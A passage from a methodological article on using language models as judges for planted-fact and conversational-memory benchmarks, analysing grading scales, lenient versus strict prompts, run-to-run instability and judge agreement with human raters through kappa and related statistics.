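| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 44.1% | 30.1% | 40.9% | 26.2% |

The correction is small for a model that nearly always finds the needle and large for one that rarely does. Mistral 7B v0.1 appears to recall more than 40% of the needles, but the real figure may be closer to 30%.

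Even these figures depend on the grade that misses are assumed to get. GPT-4 Turbo's list of tourist sights deserves a 1 for being unrelated to the San Francisco reference, but it might earn a 2 for minor relevance because it is also about things to do in San Francisco. If every miss got a 2, the same 68.2% would mean that the model found the needle in only 47% of cases. Without any assumption about the misses, the share of answers with a 4 or a 5 could be anywhere from about 21% to 80%, so a tester who uses a scale should publish how many answers got each grade.

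Machlab and Battle looked through some of the grades by hand and describe the OS X answer as an example of a rare anomaly. They report no systematic human check, and they don't say how many answers they read or how often they agreed with the judge.

GPT-4 Turbo's 25-point gap supports the paper's conclusion that recall is worse when the needle conflicts with what a model learned in training. The other eight models give it less support, since only three scored higher on Thornfield Hollow, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. The paper's text says Mistral 7B v0.1 also scored higher, but its table shows a lower score.

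### The choice of scale changes the score

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the range of the scale alone affects the scores. They had GPT-5-mini grade the same outputs with the same criteria on 13 numerical ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100, −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale and compared it with the score from the 0-to-5 range. In 14.2% of cases the two differed by more than 10 points, and in 5.7% by more than 20.

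The effect was smaller on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, than on tasks like judging writing. On average, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the checkable tasks and 19.9% on the others. Planted-fact tests are closer to the checkable tasks, although scores on some of those also moved a good deal.

Part of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs. Kim and colleagues used the same range, 0.74 to 1.48, in two experiments. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, 28.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points in one experiment and 13.8% in the other. But the most extreme results are too large to explain that way. On average, 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points with a range of 6.0 to 7.0, and 81.5% did with a range of 6.2 to 7.2. Few testers would choose such a range, but the result shows that a judge does not reliably give equivalent scores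 when the range changes.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce nearly the same verdict every time. Kim's LongMemEval judge and Memora's judges all run at temperature 0.

A judge's temperature can't always be set to 0. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of how AI agents use software tools, ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at their default temperatures because the providers did not support 0. In a separate check at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the benchmark's measure of judge alignment changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

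A judge's individual scores for a response can vary while their average stays the same. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The correlation between the average scores and the intended ranking was about 0.88 at every temperature. A researcher comparing groups of answers could have used any of the three settings, but a single grade was much less reliable at 1.0.

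Repeating the call reveals which verdicts are unstable, and those are probably the vague or borderline answers that a person should read. It doesn't reveal consistent errors, such as a judge wrongly rejecting the same paraphrase every time. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) deals with this by screening candidate judges in stages. Each must first produce well-formed output at a temperature of 0.5, which makes formatting errors more likely to appear, and then give correct verdicts at 0. Only the judges that pass are then tested for reliability when the prompt changes.

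### When a program cannot read the verdict

A program has to turn the judge's reply into a number, and this can fail even when the judge is right. *SimpleMem* (2026) tells its judge not to include both CORRECT and WRONG in its reply because that "will break the evaluation". A program that searches for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect". A JSON field avoids that problem if the program compares the whole value.

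The tester also needs a rule for replies that remain unreadable. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and rejects 80, and the program cannot read the other 20 verdicts. The score is 90.0% if those count as rejections and 91.8% if the tester leaves them out. Kim leaves unclear verdicts out of the total, but this did not affect the main LongMemEval result because all 500 answers got a grade. Leaving them out is reasonable if the failures are random, but if long or confusing answers cause most of them, doing so removes the hardest cases and probably raises the score. Calling the judge again is therefore a better first step.

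*Memory Tax* uses a judge for its multiple-choice questions only when a program can't find the chosen letter in the tested model's reply. The judge reads the reply and accepts it only if it commits to exactly one option and that option is correct.

### Choosing a design

For a single needle with a free-form answer, the judge needs only the question, the reference and the answer, and it can return a yes or no. If there are several needles, it should return a separate verdict on each, and if there are distractors, it should also record whether the answer contains them. The judge needs a separate instruction for questions about missing information. If the answers have a fixed form, a program can mark most of them, as Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) do in *LongMemEval-V2*, where a judge marks only the free-form answers.

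A numerical scale makes more sense when the tester wants to know how much of a long passage survived. Even then, the tester can ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each of ten facts from the passage instead. A score of seven out of ten means the judge found seven particular facts, whereas a grade of 3.5 out of 5 has no such definite meaning.

Yes-or-no verdicts are also easier to validate. Chroma's researchers labelled about 500 needle answers by hand as correct or incorrect and had GPT-4.1 label the same ones. They read the cases where the labels differed, revised the prompt, and repeated this until agreement passed 99%. They measured agreement on the same answers they had used to improve the prompt, so the judge may do somewhat worse on new ones. Testing it on a second labelled set would measure any drop in agreement.

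With a five-point scale, the same exercise produces 25 combinations of human grade and judge grade. People have to agree on whether the OS X answer deserves a 3 or a 4, and two people can disagree without either having misread it. The tester has to decide whether a one-grade difference counts as an error. To calculate sensitivity and specificity, the tester also needs a cut-off that turns the grades into yes or no. If the OS X answer is graded 3, it passes with a cut-off of 3 but fails with a cut-off of 4.

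## How much do the instructions and the choice of judge change the verdict?

Many researchers mark LoCoMo answers with a judge prompt that originated with Mem0, a memory system. *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full. The judge gets the question, the reference answer (which the prompt calls the "gold" answer) and the answer to be marked, and replies CORRECT or WRONG. The prompt sets a low standard for CORRECT.

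### The generous LoCoMo prompt

The prompt has one example, a question about what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii, with "A shell necklace" as the reference answer. It then instructs the judge to be generous and to count an answer as correct, even if it is much longer than the reference, "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".

Suppose this judge grades the vague answer to the PistachioAI question, "It had secured some intellectual property," against the reference "a patent". The answer passes because a patent is a kind of intellectual property, which puts the answer on the same topic even though it doesn't state the fact. "It received a government grant" might also pass, because it is about what the company received before its Series A. The prompt doesn't define how broad a topic is, so two judges could follow their instructions and still give different verdicts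 on the grant.

Under a similar rule for dates, the judge should accept a relative expression such as "last Tuesday" if it refers to the same date or time period as the reference. But the judge isn't given the conversation or its date, so it often can't determine which Tuesday the answer refers to.

*Latent Personal Memory* (2026) uses the prompt with GPT-5-mini and describes the prompt as lenient about surface form, meaning wordiness, paraphrase and date formats. Any judge of free-form answers needs this leniency, but the topic rule also lets the judge accept answers that leave out the fact.

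It is easy to mistake an answer on the same topic as the reference for one that describes the same event, as an example from *Synthius-Mem* (2026) shows. The question is what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The tested system answered that she was in a serious car accident on a family road trip to the Grand Canyon. *Synthius-Mem* counts this as correct on the grounds that both texts describe the same injury. But the answer mentions neither an injury nor pottery, and the reference mentions no accident. A judge given only these two texts can't tell whether they describe the same event.

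Researchers were still using the generous prompt in October 2026, when *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) took its grading instructions from Mem0 and a later system, EverMemOS. Other teams grade LoCoMo answers differently. *Synthius-Mem* reports that one system's developers use a five-point scale and another's haven't published their prompt.

### Deliberately wrong answers

In its audit of LoCoMo, penfieldlabs generated a wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark them with the prompts and settings from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail.

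These numbers are consistent only if nearly all of the 1,540 answers were vague. If 11% of the specific errors passed and at most two-thirds of the vague answers did, specific errors made up at most about 7% of the set, so 62.81% is essentially the acceptance rate for vague answers. This judge does little for the score of a system that names the wrong person or day, but, as penfieldlabs points out, it greatly raises the score of one that finds the right conversation without any details.

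penfieldlabs also argues that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted. That doesn't follow, because 63% is the acceptance rate for one kind of wrong answer and not a margin of error on the score. If a tenth of a system's answers are vague in this way, the judge adds about six points to its score. The comparison between two systems suffers when one of them gives many more vague answers than the other.

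The audit found 99 errors in LoCoMo's answer key, which is 6.4% of the questions. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the photo caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in a stock-photo search string that memory systems never see. Another reference answer gives a Sunday where the conversation says "last Saturday". A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

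penfieldlabs puts the highest possible score for a perfect system at about 93.6%. This assumes that the judge applies the faulty references strictly. A generous judge might well accept "a red sports car" for the Ferrari, so a perfect system could score higher than that.

The audit used one set of instructions and one judge model, so it can't show that the wording caused the wrong acceptances. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and might have accepted vague answers under a stricter prompt too. But the wording is the most likely cause, since the judge was following its instructions when it accepted an on-topic answer. Marking the same 1,540 answers with a strict prompt would test this, and penfieldlabs says its scripts are public.

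### Strict and generous instructions on the same answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of that experiment in *EdgeMem*. They tested seven memory systems on the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions and marked every answer twice, once with the generous prompt and once with a strict one. The strict prompt is nearly the same as LongMemEval's general instruction, which tells the judge to reject a response that contains only part of the required information.

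| System | Strict judge | Generous judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeMem | 61.0% | 77.9% | 16.9 |
| CompassMem | 58.7% | 77.0% | 18.3 |
| CAM | 54.9% | 75.3% | 20.3 |
| MemoryOS | 47.2% | 67.7% | 20.5 |
| MemGAS | 44.1% | 61.7% | 17.6 |
| A-Mem | 39.7% | 59.4% | 19.6 |
| SeCom | 38.1% | 53.0% | 14.9 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the generous judge added 15 to 21 points to every score, more than the gap between any two neighbours in the table. A researcher who compared A-Mem's score from the generous judge with CompassMem's from the strict one would rank A-Mem higher, although CompassMem scores 18 to 19 points more under either judge. The top system, EdgeMem, led CompassMem by 2.3 points under the strict judge and 0.9 under the generous one.

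One of the questions is what kind of beer a bar called McGee's serves. The reference answer is stout and lager, and CAM answered "stout and light beers". This is wrong under the strict rule because lager is missing, but it should pass under the topic rule because it is clearly about the bar's beer.

Cui and colleagues compared 20,013 pairs of verdicts, including some from other runs. They report that the generous judge accepted 17.7% of the answers the strict judge had rejected, and rejected 0.1% of those the strict judge had accepted. The first figure doesn't match their table, where EdgeMem's score rises from 61% with the strict judge to 78% with the generous one. Accepting 17.7% of the strict judge's rejections would have raised the score only to 68%, so the 17.7% is probably a share of all verdicts.

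The experiment changed the judge model as well as the instructions. GPT-4o used the strict prompt and GPT-4o-mini used the generous one. Random errors by the smaller model can't explain the result, because they would have moved verdicts in both directions, and almost all the changes were towards acceptance. But GPT-4o-mini may be more lenient than GPT-4o under any prompt. Running GPT-4o-mini with the strict prompt would show how much of the 15 to 21 points comes from the wording.

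### Different words for the same request

A tester can also reword the instructions without meaning to change the standard. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how such rewording affects the verdicts of 25 judges. In one task, which is close to a yes-or-no fact check, the judge reads one of 250 statements from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, and decides whether it is correct.

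Each statement came with two instructions that were meant to ask the same thing. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers ran each version twice. They then calculated

cost of rewording = agreement when the same prompt runs twice − agreement between the two wordings

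On the fact check, the cost averaged 5.7 percentage points. Some judges did much worse than others.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording | Verdicts changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Magistral Small | 19.6% | 5.6% |

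DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3 8B changed about the same number of verdicts when the prompt's wording changed. Most of DeepSeek's changes also occurred when the same prompt was rerun. Llama 3 8B almost never changed a verdict on a rerun, so nearly all of its changes came from the wording. A tester who only reran the same prompt would have concluded that Llama 3 8B was very reliable.

Hua and colleagues found earlier that using a judge removes much of the variation that prompt templates cause in a tested model's score. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that the judge's own prompt adds some variation back. This added variation is probably smaller in a planted-fact test, because a judge with a reference only has to compare two short texts, while the judges in the Bellibatlu study had to rely on general knowledge.

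Rewording the instructions caused a much larger average loss, 18.1 points, when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. This is another reason to prefer yes-or-no verdicts for planted facts.

Some of the 5.7 points may reflect real differences in meaning between the paired instructions. The researchers did not have independent readers check that the instructions were equivalent, and a judge might treat "factually correct" as stricter than "accurate". The score also measures only agreement, so a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score. The results can't show which wording is best, because each pair of wordings was tested on a different set of statements.

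*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a larger effect in a much smaller experiment. Two judges each chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, repeating every comparison 20 times under each of two prompts. Changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 pairings of judge and question. With so few pairings, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%. Choosing the better response is also more subjective than finding a fact. The second prompt both introduced the task differently and added step-by-step instructions, so either change could have caused the reversals.

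To find out whether examples, the order of the labels or a reason before the verdict helps, a tester has to change one at a time. The tester should keep the answers and the judge model the same and run each version of the instructions at least twice. Changes in the verdicts between versions matter only if they are more common than changes between reruns of the same version. If people have labelled the answers, the tester can also check whether the changed verdicts are more accurate.

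The LoCoMo prompt makes it hard to study the effect of asking a judge for reasons because it contradicts itself. It asks for a one-sentence explanation followed by CORRECT or WRONG, then tells the judge to return just the label or score in JSON. Some judges might explain first while others return only the label, and the explanation could also make the reply unreadable to the scoring program. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, only an exact CORRECT in the label field scores 1. The older records contain scores but not the judge's replies, so they can't show how many zeros came from unreadable replies.

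### The same prompt run again

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs but doesn't always remove it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, where the judge compares two responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud servers process many requests together, which can change the rounding slightly each time, but did not test this.

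The flips were concentrated on close calls. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%. Planted-fact tests should have fewer close calls than preference tests, because most answers either clearly state the fact or clearly don't. Verdicts on vague answers are the most likely to flip.

The fact check in *JudgeSense* better indicates what to expect from yes-or-no verdicts. On a rerun, 14 of the 25 judges changed no more than 1% of their verdicts, and the other 11 changed between 2% and 15%.

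Random flips mostly cancel out in a total, and Gemini's flips never changed which models topped Ayyagari's leaderboards. Flips matter more when someone reads individual verdicts. In a needle test with 1,225 answers, a 2% flip rate would change the colour of about 25 cells in the heatmap but barely change the recall percentage. A researcher who sees a single missed needle at one depth should therefore rerun the judge on that answer before looking for a cause in the tested model.

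### The same prompt with a different judge

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) compares judges on a task much like a planted-fact test. The researchers gave models passages containing false information and checked whether the answers followed the passage or the models' own knowledge. Text matching settled the clear cases, and a judge decided when an answer contained both the planted claim and the usual one, or neither.

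They chose that judge by labelling 50 outputs by hand and having ten judge configurations mark the same outputs with the same prompt. The table gives each configuration's agreement with the manual labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | $0.17 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4.7 | $0.45 | 0.92 |
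| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | $0.75 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | $0.75 | 0.88 |
| GLM-5.1 | $0.98 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.15 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.07 | 0.68 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.28 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.10 | 0.40 |

These figures are easier to interpret as numbers of answers. If half of the 50 outputs contained the fact, chance agreement would be 50%, and

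kappa = (agreement − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 × agreement − 1

A kappa of 0.92 then means that the judge agreed with the manual label on 48 of the 50 outputs, 0.88 means 47, and 0.40 means 35. The two GPT-5.4-mini settings differ by about one answer, which is no evidence that more reasoning helps. The highest and lowest scores differ by 13 answers, which is too many to attribute to chance. The most expensive judge did slightly worse than the judges that scored highest, one of which cost about a sixth as much.

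Llama 3.3 70B came last in this comparison, although it never changed its verdict when Bellibatlu and colleagues reran the same fact-checking prompt. The tasks were different, but together the results show why rerunning a prompt can't replace checking the verdicts against human labels.

A different judge can also change how the tested systems rank. Wang and colleagues had four judges grade seven memory systems on the 500 questions in the smaller LongMemEval setting.

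| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| MemGAS | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| MemSkill | 59.1 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| MemoryAgent | 42.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 39.8 |
| Mem0 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| MemoryTree | 41.4 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 40.4 |

MemLoc, Wang and colleagues' own system, comes first under every judge by 8 to 10 points. They conclude that the choice of judge makes little difference, which is right for first place but less so for the lower ranks. MemGAS leads MemSkill by 1.1 points under GPT-4o and by 5.0 under GPT-5. MemoryTree is last under GPT-4o but fourth under GPT-5. Its own score rises by only 1.2 points, but it moves up because the systems just above it lose between 1 and 4.4.

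MemSkill's exact score under GPT-4o, 59.14%, is the only score in the comparison that doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 500. It may come from a different run or calculation, in which case part of the change from 1.1 to 5.0 points isn't due to the judge. The drop in Memory-R1's score, from 45.6% to 41.2%, doesn't have this problem.

The scores also give only the minimum number of changed verdicts. Memory-R1's drop means GPT-5 accepted 22 fewer answers than GPT-4o. The two judges could have disagreed on many more answers, since an answer that only GPT-5 accepts cancels out one that only GPT-4o accepts in the score.

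Other comparisons have found smaller effects. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave similar scores to the same responses from several models. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) used four judges to score three methods on 100 LoCoMo questions, and the same method scored highest with every judge. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, so the judges agreed less about individual answers than about which method was best.

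Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest of those four judges, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was the most lenient. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave every system its lowest or joint lowest score, so a tester can't assume a judge will be lenient just because an earlier model from the same company was.

### Which instructions to use

Marking an answer wrong when it gives only part of the required information is probably the most useful protection against wrong acceptances. This rule rejects "some intellectual property" when the correct answer is a patent, and "stout and light beers" when it is stout and lager. *CoMem* (2026) uses a similar rule for LoCoMo. Its judge accepts any match in meaning, including a date written differently, but rejects contradictions, omissions and refusals.

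It is harder to estimate how often the strict judge wrongly rejects an answer. On EdgeMem's 1,540 answers, the generous judge accepted about 260 more than the strict judge did. Cui and colleagues did not have people label those extra answers, so the true score could lie anywhere between the strict judge's 61%, if none of them contained the fact, and the generous judge's 78%, if all of them did.

A tester can narrow this range by marking all the answers with both prompts and having a person read a random 100 of those on which the verdicts differ. If 30 of the 100 contain the fact, the strict prompt wrongly rejected about 78 of the 260 answers with differing verdicts and correctly rejected the other 182. This check misses answers that both prompts get wrong, so the person should also read some on which the verdicts agree.

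The strict rule works worst when the reference contains more than the question asks for. With the San Francisco needle, for example, a judge following the rule rejects "Eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" because it leaves out the weather. If the tester doesn't care about the weather, it is better to remove it from the reference. A general instruction to be generous would also get this answer accepted, but the judge would then accept "Spend some time in a park" too.

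Telling the judge which kinds of partial match to accept is safer than telling it to be generous. Wangsajaya and colleagues allow partial matches but give the judge an example of what to accept and what to reject: "Trump" matches "Donald Trump", but "Hudson Williams" does not match "Hudson Lee". They also tell the judge to reject an answer that needs strong inference to reach the reference, and to consider only the final answer if the response has one. The last rule covers responses that mention several possibilities before settling on one.

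For the PistachioAI needle, a tester could write: "Accept any wording that makes clear that the company received a patent. Reject an answer that names only a broader category, or that lists a patent as one of several possibilities." The paraphrase about the patent office then passes, and the vague answer and the list of guesses fail, without anyone having to decide what counts as the same topic.

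## How closely do judges agree with human raters?

To check a judge, testers have people mark some of the same answers and calculate percent agreement, the share of those answers on which the verdicts match. This measure is easy to understand, but a judge can score well on it while marking the fact as present in nearly every answer that lacks it.

### Cohen's kappa

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied whether a model's internal activity reveals what it will do next. They extracted short descriptions from a model partway through writing a program, and a judge decided whether each description matched the code the model went on to write. The judge's task resembles a needle test, since it compares free-form text with something the researchers already know. Twelve people labelled 130 of the descriptions, and two judges labelled the same ones. The table compares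 GPT-5's verdicts with the human labels. "No" includes descriptions that were malformed or gave no information.

| | GPT-5 says yes | GPT-5 says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 121 | 1 | 122 |
| Person says no | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 128 | 2 | 130 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 122 of the 130 descriptions (93.8%), the same number as a program that always answered "yes" would have.

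Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement assumes that each rater says yes as often as it really did, but on descriptions picked at random. For GPT-5,

observed agreement = 122 ÷ 130 = 0.9385

chance agreement = (122/130 × 128/130) + (8/130 × 2/130) = 0.9250

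kappa = (0.9385 − 0.9250) ÷ (1 − 0.9250) = 0.18

For the program that always prints "yes", chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 substantial and one above 0.8 almost perfect, but these cut-offs are only a convention.

The other judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 125 descriptions, only three more than GPT-5. But it rejected six of the eight that people had rejected, and its kappa was 0.69. Sen Sharma and colleagues used Claude for their experiments and GPT-5 only as a cross-check, so GPT-5's leniency doesn't affect their main results. The cross-check is weak, though, because GPT-5 rejected only one of the nine descriptions that Claude rejected, even though the two judges agreed 93.1% of the time.

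### When one label is rare

Both kappas depend mostly on the same eight wrong descriptions. If GPT-5 had rejected two of them instead of one, its kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.34. Claude rejected six of the eight, which is compatible with a true specificity (the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects) of anywhere from about 35% to 97%. A tester who publishes a kappa should therefore also publish the four counts used to calculate it.

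Kappa also depends on the share of answers that contain the fact. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the answers that contain the fact and rejects 90% of those that don't. If half the answers contain it, the judge agrees with human raters 92.5% of the time and kappa is 0.85. If 97% contain it, as in a needle test on a strong model, agreement rises to 94.9% but kappa falls to 0.49. Kappas from two samples are therefore hard to compare unless this share was about the same in both. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on it, so they avoid this problem.

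When one label is very rare, kappa can be negative even if two judges agree on most cases. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to confirm that an attack has made a model fail, reports 87% agreement between two judges and a kappa of −0.05. The published rates correspond to 30 cases. One judge passed one case and the other passed three different ones, so they disagreed on four and agreed that the other 26 were failures. Percent agreement can also be much higher than kappa when the labels are less unbalanced. The gap was 34 to 41 points for the 21 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested on a benchmark of human preferences.

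An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems answer questions about long logs of an AI agent's actions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge agreed with people on 92.67% of 300 items. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85 if the judge and the people each accepted half the answers, but only 0.59 if they each accepted 90%. The higher value is more plausible because most of the systems tested answered between about 20% and 70% of the questions correctly.

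### How well people agree with each other

People also disagree about whether an answer contains a fact, especially if they have no rule for vague answers. Even with a rule, they misread answers or overlook a wrong date. Agreement between two people is therefore a fairer standard for a judge than 100%. A judge that agrees with a person 90% of the time is doing well if a second person would agree 88% of the time, but badly if a second person would agree 99% of the time.

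Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, measured how closely human annotators agreed with each other and how closely language models agreed with them. They used 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, on subjects ranging from general knowledge to technical support and company filings. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The kappa between two annotators averaged 0.801. Fifty-four models then judged the same answers, and the researchers averaged each model's kappa with the three annotators.

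Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa, at 0.813. GPT-4.5 had 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.768. Han and colleagues placed 27 of the 54 judges in their top tier, meaning these judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better.

The researchers first dropped every judge whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. But correlation only measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores, so a judge that marks every answer slightly too low can have a very high correlation and still rarely give the same mark as a person. Nine of the 36 missed the top tier once the researchers looked at kappa.

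Four judges agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and suggest that the pattern could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult answers. Statistically, we should also expect this pattern from an accurate judge. If half the answers are correct, and each person marks 90% of all the answers correctly, with independent errors, then two people agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), a kappa of 0.64. A judge that is always right agrees with each person 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.80.

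By the same reasoning, if two annotators have a kappa of 0.80 with each other, a perfect judge should have a kappa of about 0.89 with each of them, the square root of 0.80. This estimate is rough because the real scale had three marks and annotators may share some errors. Still, it suggests that the best judges, at 0.81, were about as accurate as one annotator and had room to improve.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used a task on which people rarely disagree. They had nine models answer 400 quiz questions with short reference answers from the TriviaQA dataset, then compared 13 judges: eleven language models, exact match and substring match. The guidelines for human raters covered the usual borderline cases. For example, if the reference is "December 20", then "December" is wrong, but "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra detail is not incorrect.

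Three people marked 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average. This figure overstates how well they agreed with each other, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Agreement between any two of them works out to about 97%.

Thakur and colleagues first measured agreement with kappa but later switched to a similar measure, Scott's pi. If a judge says yes much more often than people do, kappa includes part of that difference in its estimate of chance agreement, even though the tester wants to detect such leniency. Scott's pi avoids this by using the average of the two raters' rates. The two measures often give similar results. For GPT-5 in the table above, pi is 0.17 and kappa is 0.18.

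The three human raters had an average pi of 0.96 with the majority. The best judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, had 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.87. The judges' scores are higher than any kappa in the study by Han and colleagues, but the result is worse for the judges because they were clearly behind people on an easy task. All of these judges are at least two years old, and current models may have closed some of the gap.

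### Rankings and single verdicts

A judge can be wrong about many answers and still put the tested models in the right order. In the same study, substring match had a pi of only 0.64 with human raters, but its ranking of the nine models had a 0.99 correlation with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, a small model with a pi of 0.66, reached 0.98. Both ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. A judge can do this when it makes similar errors on every model's answers, since lowering all the scores by ten points doesn't change the order.

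The scores were less reliable. Even judges with a pi above 0.80 sometimes scored a model up to 5 points away from the human score, and some with more than 90% agreement were off by over 10 points. The nine models also ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were large. A judge that can rank those models may not be able to rank two memory systems that are one point apart on LoCoMo.

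### Checking many facts in long answers

The TREC text-retrieval evaluations provide the closest comparison with human raters for tests with several planted facts. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoNuggetizer, which uses a language model to list the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain and then check which of them each answer includes. That paper reported early results for 21 questions, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 56.

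The questions came from Bing's search logs and needed long answers. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and one of its nuggets was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. The judge's task is the same as in a test with several needles, although nobody planted these facts. GPT-4o received the question, an answer of up to 400 words, and at most ten nuggets at a time. For each nugget, it returned "support" if the answer fully captured the fact, "partial_support" if it captured part of it, and "not_support" otherwise. The prompt specified labels without explanations.

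Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, applied the same three labels to the same answers without seeing the model's verdicts. They marked 45 runs, each containing one system's answers to all the questions. For 36 questions, they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. The assessor who prepared the nuggets for a question also marked its answers.

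A run's main score is the average share of essential nuggets with the label "support". Pradeep and colleagues compared the ranking from the fully automatic method with the assessors' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is

tau = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau was 0.887 on the questions with edited nuggets and 0.727 on those with handwritten ones. Forty-five runs make 990 pairs, so the two methods ordered about 56 pairs differently with edited nuggets and about 135 with handwritten ones. Part of the drop comes from having fewer questions, since tau was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited nuggets.

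Agreement was much lower on individual questions. With edited nuggets, the average tau for a single question was 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when the judge used the assessors' nuggets instead of its own, so much of the disagreement came from choosing the facts rather than checking them. The 0.662 is more relevant to planted-fact tests, where the tester has already chosen the facts. Even at that level, the judge and the assessor ordered about one pair of runs in six differently on a typical question.

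Pradeep and colleagues also published the percentages of each label, which can be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. For the questions with edited nuggets, the table shows how often the judge and the assessor gave the label "support" per 100 pairs of answer and nugget.

| | Judge: support | Judge: partial or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: support | 23.8 | 11.8 | 35.6 |
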